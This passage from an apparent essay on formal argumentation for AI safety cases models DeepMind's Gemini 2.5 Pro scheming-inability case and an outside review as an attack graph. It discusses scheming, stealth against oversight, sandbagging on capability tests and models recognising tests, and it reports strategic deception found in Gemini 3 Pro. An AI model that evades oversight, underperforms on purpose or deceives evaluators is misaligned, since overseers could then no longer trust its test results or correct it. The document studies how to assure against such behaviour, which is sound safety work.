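But some conflicts may never be resolved. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a dispute in which evaluators propose a defeater, the developer's reply doesn't convince them, and each side builds its own argument. They expect investigation to show eventually whether the defeater is true, but for some questions about AI, such as whether much better prompts would reveal a dangerous ability, there may be no practical experiment that could settle the dispute. Bloomfield and Rushby also note that it may be infeasible to work out after the fact why a system based on machine learning should have its claimed properties, because it lacks the design that would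 supply reasons. AI safety cases with no open defeaters may therefore be rare.

Before the investigation ends, a company may also have to decide whether to keep running the model. If a new objection arises to a model already in use, waiting for an answer means keeping it running.

This reply refutes the idea that conflict in a safety case is always temporary, but it is less successful at showing that people need Dung's theory. When two equally strong arguments conflict, grounded semantics leaves the safety claim undecided and Assurance 2.0 leaves it unsupported. A cautious regulator would withhold approval in either case. If the regulator ranks one argument above the other, Dung's theory can give a definite answer, but that answer comes mostly from the ranking. Neither method can settle whether to withdraw a model if withdrawing it is also dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby would leave the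 final decision to the assessors, who sign a "sentencing statement" that the system is adequately safe, that it is unsafe, or that the case is insufficient to judge.

Dung's theory is more useful when many disputes are open at once. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to AI, states that one unresolved defeater leaves every claim above it unsupported, so the top claim has the same value whether one defeater is open or fifty. Suppose the developer and the reviewers can't agree about the 60 tasks but accept the live contest, and that either alone would be enough. If the graph has a separate argument from the contest, that argument is still accepted under grounded semantics, and the company can see that the dispute needn't delay its decision.

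Bloomfield and Rushby say they would like to know how much of a case a defeater puts in doubt and how much a counter-defeater repairs. With structured arguments, reviewers can find both quickly using the grounded labelling, if people have drawn the graph well. Reviewers can also use Bloomfield and Rushby's own summary rules to find how much is in doubt, but under those rules an ordinary counter-defeater repairs nothing. So "no direct application" seems right for the document a developer finally submits, but too strong for the review that comes before it.

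At least one group in assurance has used related ideas. Takai and Kido (2014), in *A Supplemental Notation of GSN Aiming for Dealing with Changes*, extended GSN to handle system changes that can challenge a previously accepted argument. Their case study suggested that the notation makes such changes easier to manage. They also showed that it can express a GSN diagram together with a confidence map, the kind of diagram that Goodenough and colleagues use for eliminative arguments.

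According to Bloomfield and Rushby, this work builds on Carneades, a system in which arguments count for or against a conclusion and their premises carry weights. Roughly, an argument against a claim stops the claim from being in only if the argument is itself in. Under a stricter standard, the arguments for the claim must also outweigh those against it. The commercial tool Astah GSN implements Takai and Kido's notation.

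This is a modest counterexample to the idea that safety engineers have no use for computed acceptance. A single case study by the notation's designers doesn't show that reviewers do better with it, and Carneades isn't Dung's framework. But the problem they chose is common in AI, because a developer that updates a model reopens every claim that rests on tests of the old version.

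## A published AI safety case and its review, encoded as a framework

Google DeepMind published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in 2025, and an outside team published a review of the safety case in April 2026. Together they provide a real argument and real objections for testing Dung's method.

### What DeepMind argued

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* presents a safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer didn't intend. Phuong and colleagues argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't do severe harm inside the company, even with the wrong aims, because it lacks the necessary abilities. They do not try to prove that its aims are right.

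One of these abilities is situational awareness, which Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) defines as being able to work out and use relevant details of the deployment setting. The other is stealth, the ability to get around basic oversight. In outline, the argument is:

```
TOP CLAIM    The model could not cause severe harm in this deployment,
             even if it were misaligned.
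PREMISE 1    To cause severe harm, it would need both top human-level
             stealth and basic situational awareness.
PREMISE 2    It lacks that level of stealth, or it lacks sufficient
             situational awareness.
```

If both premises are true, the top claim follows. Phuong and colleagues supported the stealth half of premise 1 by reasoning that oversight of employees has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so an AI under comparable oversight would need comparable skill. They cited expert opinion for the awareness half. Premise 2 rests on the model's poor performance on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

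Google has continued to use this reasoning. In November 2025 it reported that a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, had solved three of the eleven awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. External testers had found that the model showed a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google replied that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model wasn't capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. It still called the approach exploratory. In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google made the two abilities a formal threshold. When a model reaches it, Google will periodically assess the remaining risk, but it requires a safety case only at its higher, "critical" thresholds.

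### What the reviewers did and found

Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) report their review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each worked on it for about one day a week over three months, roughly four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0. To counter the bias of people who write safety cases for their own products, they set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

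Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and noted any concerns. The team then worked in structured steps, checking the scope and the logic, building a model of the system, working out how an AI inside the company could cause severe harm, weighing the evidence and looking for counterexamples. Two reviewers each took one branch of the argument, listed defeaters claim by claim, and criticised each other's lists.

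The combined list has 20 defeaters. One targets the top claim, 11 target premise 1 or the claims beneath it, and 8 target the branch for premise 2, with 4 for each set of tests. DeepMind had already acknowledged 10 of the 20. The reviewers complained that it had neither estimated the risk left by those 10 nor explained why that risk was acceptable.

Some of their findings concern what DeepMind left undefined. Phuong and colleagues wrote mostly about harm through scheming, but their top claim covers any severe harm from a misaligned model. They also didn't specify whether "internal deployment" means deployment within DeepMind alone or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use.

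The reviewers also criticised the support for the premises. DeepMind labelled its evidence about human oversight "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short analogy between AI systems and employees. DeepMind also attached test results directly to claims without arguing that the results supported the claims, a fault that Feakins and colleagues also found in another AI safety case. The reviewers judged that the tests gave only weak support for the claims about what the model could do once deployed.

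They also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against relying on the safety case:

- **The evaluations:** DeepMind's tests can't establish that the abilities are absent. This has six sub-arguments, any one of which would be enough. According to one of them, nine of the eleven awareness tests measure essentially the same thing, so there are really about three distinct tests.
- **Human oversight:** DeepMind didn't specify who oversees the model or how, and the comparison with employees is weak because AI systems can work faster and produce more than people can check.
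- **Testing the product alone:** test results for one version don't automatically apply to the next, and they say little about whether the company will keep its controls in place under commercial pressure.

The counter-cases are meant to show that DeepMind hasn't justified its conclusion, not that severe harm will occur, so they mainly undercut the argument instead of rebutting the top claim.

The review has limits. DeepMind clarified the intended top claim before the project and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers had little other contact with the company. Some of the documents they found missing may therefore exist inside Google. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if it was only research. Some of their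 complaints, such as the one about joining claims with "or", are partly about DeepMind not following the conventions of Assurance 2.0. The reviewers also praised the argument as unusually explicit and said that its gaps reflect the state of the field.

### The fragment as a graph

DeepMind's side of the fragment needs five arguments:

```
P    Severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness.
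L1   The model did poorly on the stealth tests, so it lacks stealth.
L2   The model did poorly on the awareness tests, so it lacks awareness.
T1   From P and L1: the model could not cause severe harm.
T2   From P and L2: the model could not cause severe harm.
```

The top claim appears twice because either set of tests is enough to establish premise 2. The claim stands if T1 or T2 is in.

The reviewers supply the objections. O1 is that people have caused severe losses without stealth. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows systems, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases ordinary controls failed without anyone needing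 to hide anything. If people under ordinary oversight can cause severe harm this way, DeepMind loses its reason for thinking that an AI would need exceptional stealth to do the same.

O2 is that a model with no situational awareness of its own could still cause severe harm, because its prompt may contain the information it needs. O3 is that DeepMind hasn't ruled out sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. If the model was sandbagging, poor results would show only a lower bound on its abilities.

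```
O1 --> P, T1, T2
O2 --> P, T1, T2
O3 --> L1, L2, T1, T2
```

T1 and T2 are among the targets because they contain the arguments under attack.

Nothing attacks the three objections, so all three are in after the first step. All five of DeepMind's arguments are then out. The graph has no cycles, so grounded, preferred and stable semantics give the same result. The top claim may still be true, but DeepMind's argument no longer supports it.

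Suppose DeepMind answers O3 with R3, a reply invented here for illustration. In R3, engineers train a copy of the model to do its best on both sets of tests, show that this training would have exposed any hidden ability, and get the same poor results.

| Argument | Before the review | With O1, O2 and O3 | After R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: severe harm requires both abilities | In | Out | Out |
| L1: the model lacks stealth | In | Out | In |
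| L2: the model lacks awareness | In | Out | In |
| T1 and T2: the top claim | In | Out | Out |
| O3: possible sandbagging | Not yet raised | In | Out |

R3 restores everything DeepMind concluded from its tests, but not the top claim, because O1 and O2 still defeat P.

### The smallest set of replies

R1 and R2 are also hypothetical replies, to O1 and O2 respectively. R1 might show that controls on the model's work would catch a harmful change even if nobody tried to hide it, and R2 might show that the model's prompts never contain the relevant information. Of the eight possible combinations of the three replies, only the one in which DeepMind gives all three restores the top claim.

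But premise 1 is stronger than DeepMind needs. If severe harm requires stealth and the model has none, then the model can't cause severe harm, however much it knows about its situation. The same is true of awareness. DeepMind's own diagram already contains the two halves of premise 1 as separate claims, so we can build a separate argument from each:

```
Q1   Severe harm requires stealth.
Q2   Severe harm requires situational awareness.
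T3   From Q1 and L1: the model could not cause severe harm.
T4   From Q2 and L2: the model could not cause severe harm.
```

O1 --> Q1, T3
O2 --> Q2, T4
O3 --> L1, L2, T3, T4
```

| Replies given | Top claim as DeepMind drew it | Top claim with two separate routes |
|---|---|---|
| None, or any one | Out | Out |
| R1 and R2 | Out | Out |
| R1 and R3 | Out | In |
| R2 and R3 | Out | In |
| All three | In | In |

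If the stealth and awareness routes are separate, DeepMind needs only two replies. One must be R3, which addresses sandbagging, and the other can defend either route.

The same method works on the reviewers' full list of 20 defeaters. Suppose each is sound until answered and needs its own reply. With the argument as drawn, DeepMind would have to answer 16: the one on the top claim, all 11 in the branch for premise 1, and the four on whichever set of tests it relied on. If the routes were separate, it would have to answer 13 to restore the stealth route, or only 9 to restore the awareness route. Most of the drop from 16 to 9 comes from six defeaters about human oversight, which matter only to the claim that severe harm requires stealth.

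These counts don't measure difficulty, since one hard objection can take more work than ten easy ones, and some of the defeaters overlap. They can still help a developer decide where to start. In the graph, sandbagging blocks both routes, while many of the objections to premise 1 block only one. The list alone might suggest starting with premise 1, because more than half of its items concern that premise and sandbagging appears as one item under each set of tests.

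The computation was trivial, and a careful reader could have found the same answer by hand. Most of the benefit came from having to decide exactly what each objection attacks. Splitting premise 1 in two also required noticing that "both" was unnecessary, which no labelling algorithm would have detected. A system such as ASPIC+ could have built the two routes automatically, but only if the user had supplied the necessary strict rules.

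### Choices that settled the answer

**Changing "or" to "and" in premise 2.** The reviewers recommended changing premise 2 to require that the model lack both abilities. DeepMind could then weaken premise 1 to the claim that severe harm requires at least one of them. Neither O1 nor O2 attacks this weaker claim, because the people in O1 understood their situation and the model in O2 has stealth. Only O3 would remain, and R3 alone would restore the top claim.

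This is harder for DeepMind than it looks, because the reviewers also describe scenarios in which an employee's mistake leads a model to cause severe harm. The model doesn't need stealth or awareness in these scenarios, though both would help it. This is a new objection to the weaker premise, so DeepMind would again need two replies. Combining O1 and O2 suggests the same objection, since one removes the need for stealth and the other removes the need for awareness. But the graph doesn't generate the objection, so somebody has to think of it and add it.

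**The scope of the claim.** O1 relies on accidents at CrowdStrike and Knight Capital, whereas DeepMind was writing about scheming. DeepMind could therefore limit premise 1 to harm through scheming, but the broad top claim would then no longer follow from it. It could limit the top claim too, as the reviewers recommended. O1 would then no longer be a direct counterexample, although it would still cast doubt on the assumption that ordinary oversight stops everyone but the most skilled. The reviewers understood the broad wording to be intentional, because DeepMind expected oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. Narrowing it would therefore give up part of what DeepMind meant to claim.

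The reviewers objected that DeepMind hadn't shown that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't underperform on purpose, but they offered no evidence that it did. The graph treats this objection as a full counterargument, so L1 and L2 are out. Someone who thinks objectors should bring evidence would leave O3 off the graph, and DeepMind would then need only R1 or R2 to restore the top claim by one of the separate routes. For a system that might cause severe harm, it seems right to put the burden of proof on the developer, but that is a policy decision and not a result of the calculation.

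**The semantics.** DeepMind might try a cheaper answer to O3. A model has to recognise a test in order to underperform on purpose, and the awareness tests suggest that this model couldn't. Call this argument C. It relies on L2, which O3 attacks, so C and O3 attack each other:

```
C <--> O3
```

Suppose DeepMind uses C instead of R3 and has also answered O1 and O2. Grounded semantics leaves the top claim undecided. Preferred semantics gives two extensions, one containing the top claim and the other containing O3, so a regulator who required only credulous acceptance would accept the claim.

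Grounded semantics gives the better answer because C uses the awareness tests to defend the awareness tests. The reviewers noticed the same circularity without any formal theory, writing that the safety case assumes the absence of the capability it is meant to rule out.

### Why "severe harm" is hard to draw as an attack

Phuong and colleagues never defined "severe harm". In a separate paper, DeepMind researchers described it as harm serious enough to "significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers couldn't assess the claim without a threshold, so they chose their own: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

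One could represent the missing definition as an objection that attacks every argument containing the phrase. Those arguments would then all be out until DeepMind defined it. But any definition, even an absurd one under which only human extinction counts as severe, would remove the objection and appear in the graph as a successful reply.

More importantly, the definition of severe harm determines which other attacks exist. By the reviewers' threshold, the CrowdStrike outage counts as severe harm but Knight Capital's loss doesn't, so only one of their two main examples supports O1. If severe harm meant lasting damage to humanity as a whole, neither example would count.

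| Threshold for severe harm | CrowdStrike | Knight Capital | Smallest sets of replies, with separate routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of more than $1 billion | Counts | Doesn't count | R1 and R3, or R2 and R3 |
| Lasting damage to humanity as a whole | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | R3 alone |

In the second row the top claim is weaker, so O1 disappears and DeepMind needs one fewer reply, although neither the model nor the evidence has changed. A reader who saw only the labels would think the safety case had improved.

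So the developer and the reviewers should agree on what the main terms mean before they draw the graph. If they later change a definition, they should recheck every attack.

### Inheriting a case and its open objections

In August 2026, Barrett and Bloomfield returned to DeepMind's safety case with a different team. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical robotics company, RobotCorp, that wants a Gemini 2.5 agent to write code for its robots. RobotCorp includes DeepMind's argument, and the objections to it, in its own safety case. It replaces "severe harm" with a much lower threshold: a loss of more than $10 million, any death or more than one casualty. Knight Capital's loss would meet this threshold.

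Barrett and colleagues recorded 18 defeaters in a table that gives the target, status and severity of each. Eleven concern the inherited argument that the model lacks the ability to scheme, four concern RobotCorp's controls and three concern the structure of the case. Only one no longer applies, because RobotCorp withdrew the assumption it attacked. The other 17 are still open in some form. Barrett and colleagues caution that an open defeater marks a place that needs more evidence or argument, and isn't evidence that the case will fail. This reading is sensible for an unfinished case, but it is more lenient than Dung's labelling, which would label the target "out".

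Some entries contain information that a plain list of objections would leave out. For example, one objection is that a model might recognise the tests and change its behaviour. Barrett and colleagues rate this as high severity for the inherited argument and inapplicable to the controls, which don't depend on the test results. A graph would represent the second rating by having no attack from this objection on the arguments about controls.

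Another entry notes that the claims about stealth and awareness both rest on the same method of testing. This is a reason to draw an objection to that method, such as O3, as a single node that attacks both claims. The entry itself is also awkward to draw as an attack, because a shared method isn't a reason to think that either claim is false.

The table can't show whether RobotCorp's top claim survives. The part of the case about the robots' code has three branches: the inherited argument, physical limits on the robots, and checks on the code. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet justified how the three combine to give the required level of safety. Until they do, nobody can calculate how much a failure of the inherited branch would matter. They expect to remove that branch from a future version.

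A second table covers ten objections to the oversight argument, several of which the April reviewers had raised. Barrett and colleagues mark four as cancelled because these attacked the assumption that human reviewers can outmatch the agent, and RobotCorp's new controls don't rely on it. They give separate answers to three more, about timing. They deliberately leave sandbagging untreated, partly because the new checks examine the code itself, regardless of the model's test scores.

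Marking defeaters as "cancelled" rather than "refuted" is useful because a refuted defeater is out, attacked by an accepted argument, whereas a cancelled one is still in but has nothing left to attack. If RobotCorp marked both kinds as closed and an engineer later brought back the old assumption about human reviewers, the four cancelled defeaters would defeat it again, but the table would still list them as closed.

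## Why probabilistic evidence strains accept-or-reject semantics

One argument that a model can't carry out a cyberattack is that it failed all 60 tasks in a test. Suppose the tasks are independent and representative of the work an attack involves. A model that can solve a fraction p of such tasks fails all 60 with probability (1 − p)⁶⁰. This probability is 5% when p is about 4.9%, which is therefore the 95% upper confidence bound on the model's success rate. A model at that bound would have a 63% chance of solving at least one of the next 20 tasks. Getting the bound below 1% would take 299 failures in a row.

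Whoever writes the rule leading from the test results to the claim must decide whether 4.9% is low enough to support the word "cannot", because no semantics determines this. After that, the number does not affect the labels.

Accept-or-reject labels also hide the size of an objection. If the test machine never started on 14 of the tasks, the premise that the log records 60 completed runs is false, and argument A is out. Yet the other 46 failures still give an upper bound of about 6.3%. According to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), qualitative defeaters in general either refute their target or leave it unchanged. The developer can restore A by rewriting the premise to mention 46 runs, but the labels don't show that such a small repair is enough.

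### Ten likely premises

Suppose a safety claim needs ten premises, assessors give each a probability of 0.95, and nobody objects to any of them. All ten are then acceptable under Dung's theory, and strict closure in ASPIC+ requires accepting their conjunction too. If the premises are independent, the conjunction has a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If nobody knows how they are related, its probability is only guaranteed to be at least 0.50, because no two premises might ever be false together, in which case the ten 0.05 chances of error would add up to 0.50.

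Requiring a higher probability for each premise only postpones the problem, which philosophers call the lottery paradox. Suppose a company runs 20 monitors and knows that exactly one is faulty, but not which. Each monitor works with probability 0.95. Anyone who accepts every statement with a probability of at least 0.95 will accept that all 20 work, which contradicts what the company knows.

ASPIC+ avoids the contradiction. Any 19 of the statements provide an argument against the twentieth, so there are 20 preferred extensions, each leaving out one statement, and the grounded extension contains none of them. But grounded semantics is too cautious about any single monitor. With 1,000 monitors, it leaves the statement that monitor 7 works undecided, even though that statement has a 99.9% chance of being true. The labels depend on which statements conflict, so a conjunction that is barely likelier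 than not can be accepted while a near certainty is left undecided.

### Putting probabilities on the graph

One repair is to keep Dung's definitions and treat the graph as uncertain. In the constellations approach, one of two that the computer scientist Anthony Hunter distinguished, each argument has a probability of belonging in the graph. The analyst lists every graph that could result, applies an ordinary semantics to each, and adds up the probabilities of the graphs in which A is accepted.

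Take the hacking dispute before the reviewer raised D, so that C attacks B and B attacks A. Suppose A certainly belongs in the graph, the objection B belongs with probability 0.3, and the reply C with probability 0.8. If B and C are independent, the four possible graphs are:

| Arguments in the graph | Probability | Label of A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | In |
| A and C | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | In |
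| A and B | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | Out |
| A, B and C | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | In |

A is in with probability 0.94. It is defeated only if B holds and C doesn't, so its probability depends on how often that happens. If C fails only when B holds, that happens with probability 0.2, and A is in with probability 0.80. If C always holds when B does, A is certain to be in.

The lower figure is a concern because a model that hides its ability from ordinary testers may also resist the fine-tuning meant to bring it out, which would make B right and C wrong for the same reason. An assessor could drop the assumption of independence and give every combination of arguments its own probability, but 20 uncertain arguments have 1,048,576 combinations.

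It is also unclear what the 0.3 measures. It could be the probability that B's premise is true, that B is a good objection, or that a regulator will take B seriously, and these can differ a lot. It can't be the probability that B exists, because the reviewer has already raised it. The 0.94 is the probability that one argument for the model being incapable of an attack survives, not the probability that the model is incapable of one. The claim might be true even if A is defeated, and A might survive even if the 60 failures were partly luck.

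The epistemic approach, Hunter's other category, keeps the graph fixed and gives each argument a degree of belief, subject to constraints on which combinations are allowed. A common constraint, coherence, requires that the beliefs in an argument and its attacker add up to no more than 1. The numbers above violate it because B and C add up to 1.1. If the assessor lowers B to 0.2, belief in A can be anything from 0 to 0.8, so coherence limits the belief in A but doesn't determine it.

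Undercutting creates a further problem. Suppose it is certain that the tasks had a ten-minute limit, and everyone agrees that this undercuts A. If the number on A represents belief in its conclusion, coherence requires that belief to be zero, even though the model may well be incapable. The number must therefore represent belief that the argument succeeds, and the assessor still needs a separate probability for the claim.

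### Degrees of strength

Gradual semantics, which gives each argument a score instead of a label, can also handle graphs that contain support. In a weighted bipolar graph, each argument starts with a base score between 0 and 1, and a formula adjusts it for the argument's attackers and supporters. A popular formula called DF-QuAD works as follows:

1. Combine the attackers' strengths into one number, 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…, and do the same for the supporters.
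2. If the attackers' number is larger by d, multiply the base score by 1 − d.
3. If the supporters' number is larger by d, move the base score a fraction d of the way towards 1.

With base scores of 1 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.8 for C, DF-QuAD gives B a strength of 0.06 and A a strength of 0.94, which matches the constellations result. The two methods agree on any tree of attacks whose arguments are independent, so a DF-QuAD score in such a graph can be read as a probability. A rival formula, the quadratic energy model, gives A a strength of about 0.97 from the same inputs.

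That reading fails once support is added. Suppose the claim P, that the model is safe to release, has a base score of 0.5 and two supporting subclaims with strengths of 0.9. DF-QuAD gives P a strength of 0.995. If an objection then reduces one subclaim's strength to zero, P still has a strength of 0.95, even though it depends on both subclaims. The formula treats supporters as independent reasons for P, a mistake similar to the one in deductive support.

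Attack and support can also cancel out. If a log of failed tests supports a claim with strength 1, and another laboratory's report of a successful attack opposes it with strength 1, the claim returns to its base score, which is the score it would have if nobody had tested the model.

A formula can't be right or wrong until somebody specifies what the score is supposed to measure, and Prakken (2024), in *An Abstract and Structured Account of Dialectical Argument Strength*, argues that work on gradual semantics should say so explicitly. He separates several kinds of strength:

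- **Inferential:** how well the premises support the conclusion, taking the argument by itself.
- **Contextual:** how well the conclusion holds up against a given set of other arguments, which is what Dung's theory models.
- **Dialectical:** how few openings the argument leaves for successful attacks later in the discussion.
- **Rhetorical:** how well it persuades an audience, which is a matter for psychology.

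An argument can be dialectically strong, meaning hard to challenge, while giving little reason to believe its conclusion. Prakken notes that decision-makers often justify their decisions as sparsely as possible to reduce the chance of a successful appeal. Similarly, a developer who publishes one vague premise may have a dialectically stronger argument than one who publishes ten precise premises, while giving much less reason to believe the conclusion. A regulator who rewarded dialectical strength would encourage developers to write less. Prakken also proves that most of the principles researchers have proposed for argument strength fail for his dialectical notion. These principles therefore can't serve as a general test of whether a scoring formula is reasonable, and a safety case would need principles chosen for its own purpose.

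### Weighing the evidence

Safety engineers have mostly started from probability instead of from graphs. Assurance 2.0 uses confirmation measures because a high probability for a claim isn't enough: the assessor may have been nearly certain beforehand and learned nothing from the test. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend came out of the wartime codebreaking of I. J. Good and Alan Turing. For a claim C and evidence E it is:

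```
log [ P(E given C) / P(E given not-C) ]
```

Suppose an incapable model is certain to fail all 60 tasks, and a capable one solves each task with probability 0.05. A capable model then fails all 60 with probability 0.046, and the ratio inside the brackets is about 22. Now add some chance that a shared fault, such as the ten-minute limit, would have made even a capable model fail everything:

| Chance of a shared fault | Chance that a capable model fails all 60 | Ratio | Probability of incapability, starting from 50% |
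|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.046 | 22 | 96% |
| 10% | 0.14 | 7.1 | 88% |
| 50% | 0.52 | 1.9 | 66% |

This seems a much better account of an undercutting objection than deleting the argument, because the objection weakens the evidence by an amount that depends on how likely the fault is. The calculation also shows that more testing of the same kind has limited value. In the last row, the ratio could never exceed 2, even with a million tasks. Bloomfield and Rushby derive a related rule: a second piece of evidence helps most when it would be surprising given the first piece alone, but expected if the claim is true. After 60 failures under a ten-minute limit, another 60 under the same limit would not be surprising, so they would add little support.

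Confirmation measures don't fit easily into an argument graph, though, because support doesn't always pass from a claim to its consequences. In an example Bloomfield and Rushby discuss, learning that a card is an ace supports the claim that it is the ace of hearts, whose probability rises from 1/52 to 1/4. The ace of hearts is red, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that the card is red. They propose requiring evidence for every part of a compound claim. This rule handles the ace example, and it would stop a developer from using hacking tests alone to support the claim that a model is both incapable of hacking and honest.

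They prefer assessors to experiment with numbers and then make an informal judgement, rather than apply a fixed numerical threshold. This is sensible given how much the table depends on guesses.

### Adding up the doubts

Once assessors have accepted the evidence, they still need to calculate confidence in the top claim from confidence in the claims below it. Bloomfield and Rushby originally proposed two rules for this. The product rule multiplies the confidence in all the subclaims and the sideclaim. The sum-of-doubts rule adds up the doubts in them, where doubt is one minus confidence. For the ten premises at 0.95, the product rule gives a confidence of 0.60 and the sum-of-doubts rule gives 0.50.

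*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* lists independence as an assumption of both rules, but the sum of doubts doesn't need it. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, however they are related. The sum of doubts is therefore the safer rule when several claims depend on the same team or the same test software.

Both rules produce very low numbers in a large case. If every step combines four inputs and all the evidence has a confidence of 0.99, the product rule gives 0.96 after one level, 0.85 after two, about half after three and less than 0.1 after four. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes the same problem in a small fragment of a cyber case. The fragment's claim was that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days, and each of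 its seven inputs would need a confidence of 99.3% for that claim to reach 95%.

Thoroughness makes a safety case look weaker, because each extra claim can only lower its total confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors adjust the result by hand to reflect better-justified steps, but the adjustment then matters more than the calculation.

In December 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby withdrew their general recommendation of both rules. They explain in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) that the results are always very low and largely ignore the shape of the argument. Their new method depends on why a claim has several subclaims. The subclaims may cover separate parts of a problem, in which case a doubt about any of them counts against the whole. Or they may address the same worry in different ways, as when engineers look for the same faults by testing a program and by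 analysing its code. If each method has a 10% chance of missing a fault, both miss it with probability 1% if they are independent, and at most 10% if they aren't. In this second case, confidence in the claim can be higher than confidence in each subclaim, which neither of the old rules allowed.

Even a good number for the top claim isn't yet an estimate of risk. Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier report connects the two for aircraft. Let c be the confidence that a system has no dangerous fault, and q the chance that a faulty system fails on any one use. The chance of n uses without a failure is:

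```
c + (1 - c)(1 - q)^n
```

If c is 0.9, this never drops below 0.9, however long the system operates. But a regulator who approves ten aircraft types at that level should expect one of them to be faulty, so the second term matters too. A record of use without failures helps show that q is small. Regulators can therefore approve a few aircraft for a few months, then approve a larger fleet as the record grows. An AI developer could release a model in stages for the same reason, but each update would weaken the record, because it comes from the old version.

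### Keeping doubt separate from ignorance

A probability of 0.5 can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there isn't any. A Bayesian network doesn't record this difference directly. It has a node for each uncertain statement, and each node has a table giving its probability for every combination of values of the nodes it depends on. The network can represent a fault shared by two tests, which the product rule can't, but a claim that depends on ten yes-or-no statements needs a table of 1,024 rows.

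Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster began in 1967 and Glenn Shafer extended in 1976, lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. Its best-known difficulty arises when experts disagree. Suppose two analysts explain why a model failed its tests. One is almost sure that the model lacks the ability, and the other that it hid the ability. Each gives a 1% chance to a faulty test machine.

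| Explanation | Analyst 1 | Analyst 2 | Combined | Combined after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 |
| The test machine was faulty | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| The model hid its ability | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.32 |

Dempster's rule multiplies the two sets of beliefs, discards the contradictory combinations and rescales the rest. The faulty machine is the only possibility left, so the rule treats it as certain, although both analysts thought it very unlikely.

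*A Framework for Non-Monotonic Reasoning About Probabilistic Assumptions* (2013) discusses a conflict of this form and Shafer's reply to it. Shafer says the result is correct if both experts are perfectly reliable, because each has completely ruled out the other's favourite. If they aren't, he says, the assessor should first discount their opinions. The last column discounts the first analyst by 1% and the second by 2%, with the remaining 0.01 uncommitted.

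The discounted answer is more reasonable, but it makes the first analyst's view twice as likely as the second's only because their discounts differ by one point, and nobody could justify discounts that precisely. *A Framework for Non-Monotonic Reasoning About Probabilistic Assumptions* raises the deeper objection that the theory requires people to judge the experts' reliability as if they hadn't seen what the experts said. In practice, the disagreement is the best evidence that one of them is wrong. An argument graph handles this better because it shows the disagreement as a conflict that somebody should investigate.

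Subjective logic, developed by Audun Jøsang, describes an opinion with three numbers that add up to 1, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. A fourth number, the base rate, is the probability to assume without evidence. With r observations in favour, s against and the usual allowance of 2 for prior ignorance, belief is r/(r + s + 2) and uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2). For the claim that the model will fail a task of this kind, the 60 failures therefore give a belief of 0.97 and an uncertainty of 0.03. This calculation does not strengthen the inference from failing such tasks to being unable to attack.

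*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) extends this to a whole GSN diagram. It gives an opinion to every goal, assumption and piece of evidence, and replaces each arrow with a rule for passing opinions upwards. Separate rules cover subgoals that must all hold, subgoals that are alternatives, and several sources of evidence for one goal. Each arrow also has two opinions, one about how far to believe the conclusion if the premise is true and one about how far to believe it if the premise is false.

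In their worked example, three pieces of evidence have beliefs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the top goal gets a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21. Even when all the evidence is certain, belief in the top goal is only 0.86, because each inference step adds some uncertainty. This improves on the belief-function proposals that *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) criticised for leaving out confidence in the inferences, because an assessor can record doubt about the evidence separately from doubt about what follows from it.

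In their example, Herd and colleagues make the questionable assumption that if a premise is false, the conclusion is certainly false. As a result, disbelief in a test result becomes disbelief in the safety claim, whereas Assurance 2.0 deliberately leaves such a claim unsupported. Users who notice the problem can avoid it by choosing different opinions for the arrows.

Herd and colleagues also acknowledge that several of their rules require independent evidence, and that practitioners often break this condition, for example by calculating several metrics from the same dataset. The problem is likely to be common in AI safety cases, because almost all the evidence in one concerns a single model. This version of the method covers support and context but not attack, though some of its designers published a separate treatment of defeaters in 2025.

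*Certus* includes defeaters from the start and represents confidence in each one as a fuzzy set, a set that allows degrees of membership. Because users write their own formulas, the tool checks the formulas against 12 rules for how defeaters should behave before it calculates anything. These checks guard against some absurd results, but not against a poor estimate of a defeater's credibility.

### Twelve methods and their counter-examples

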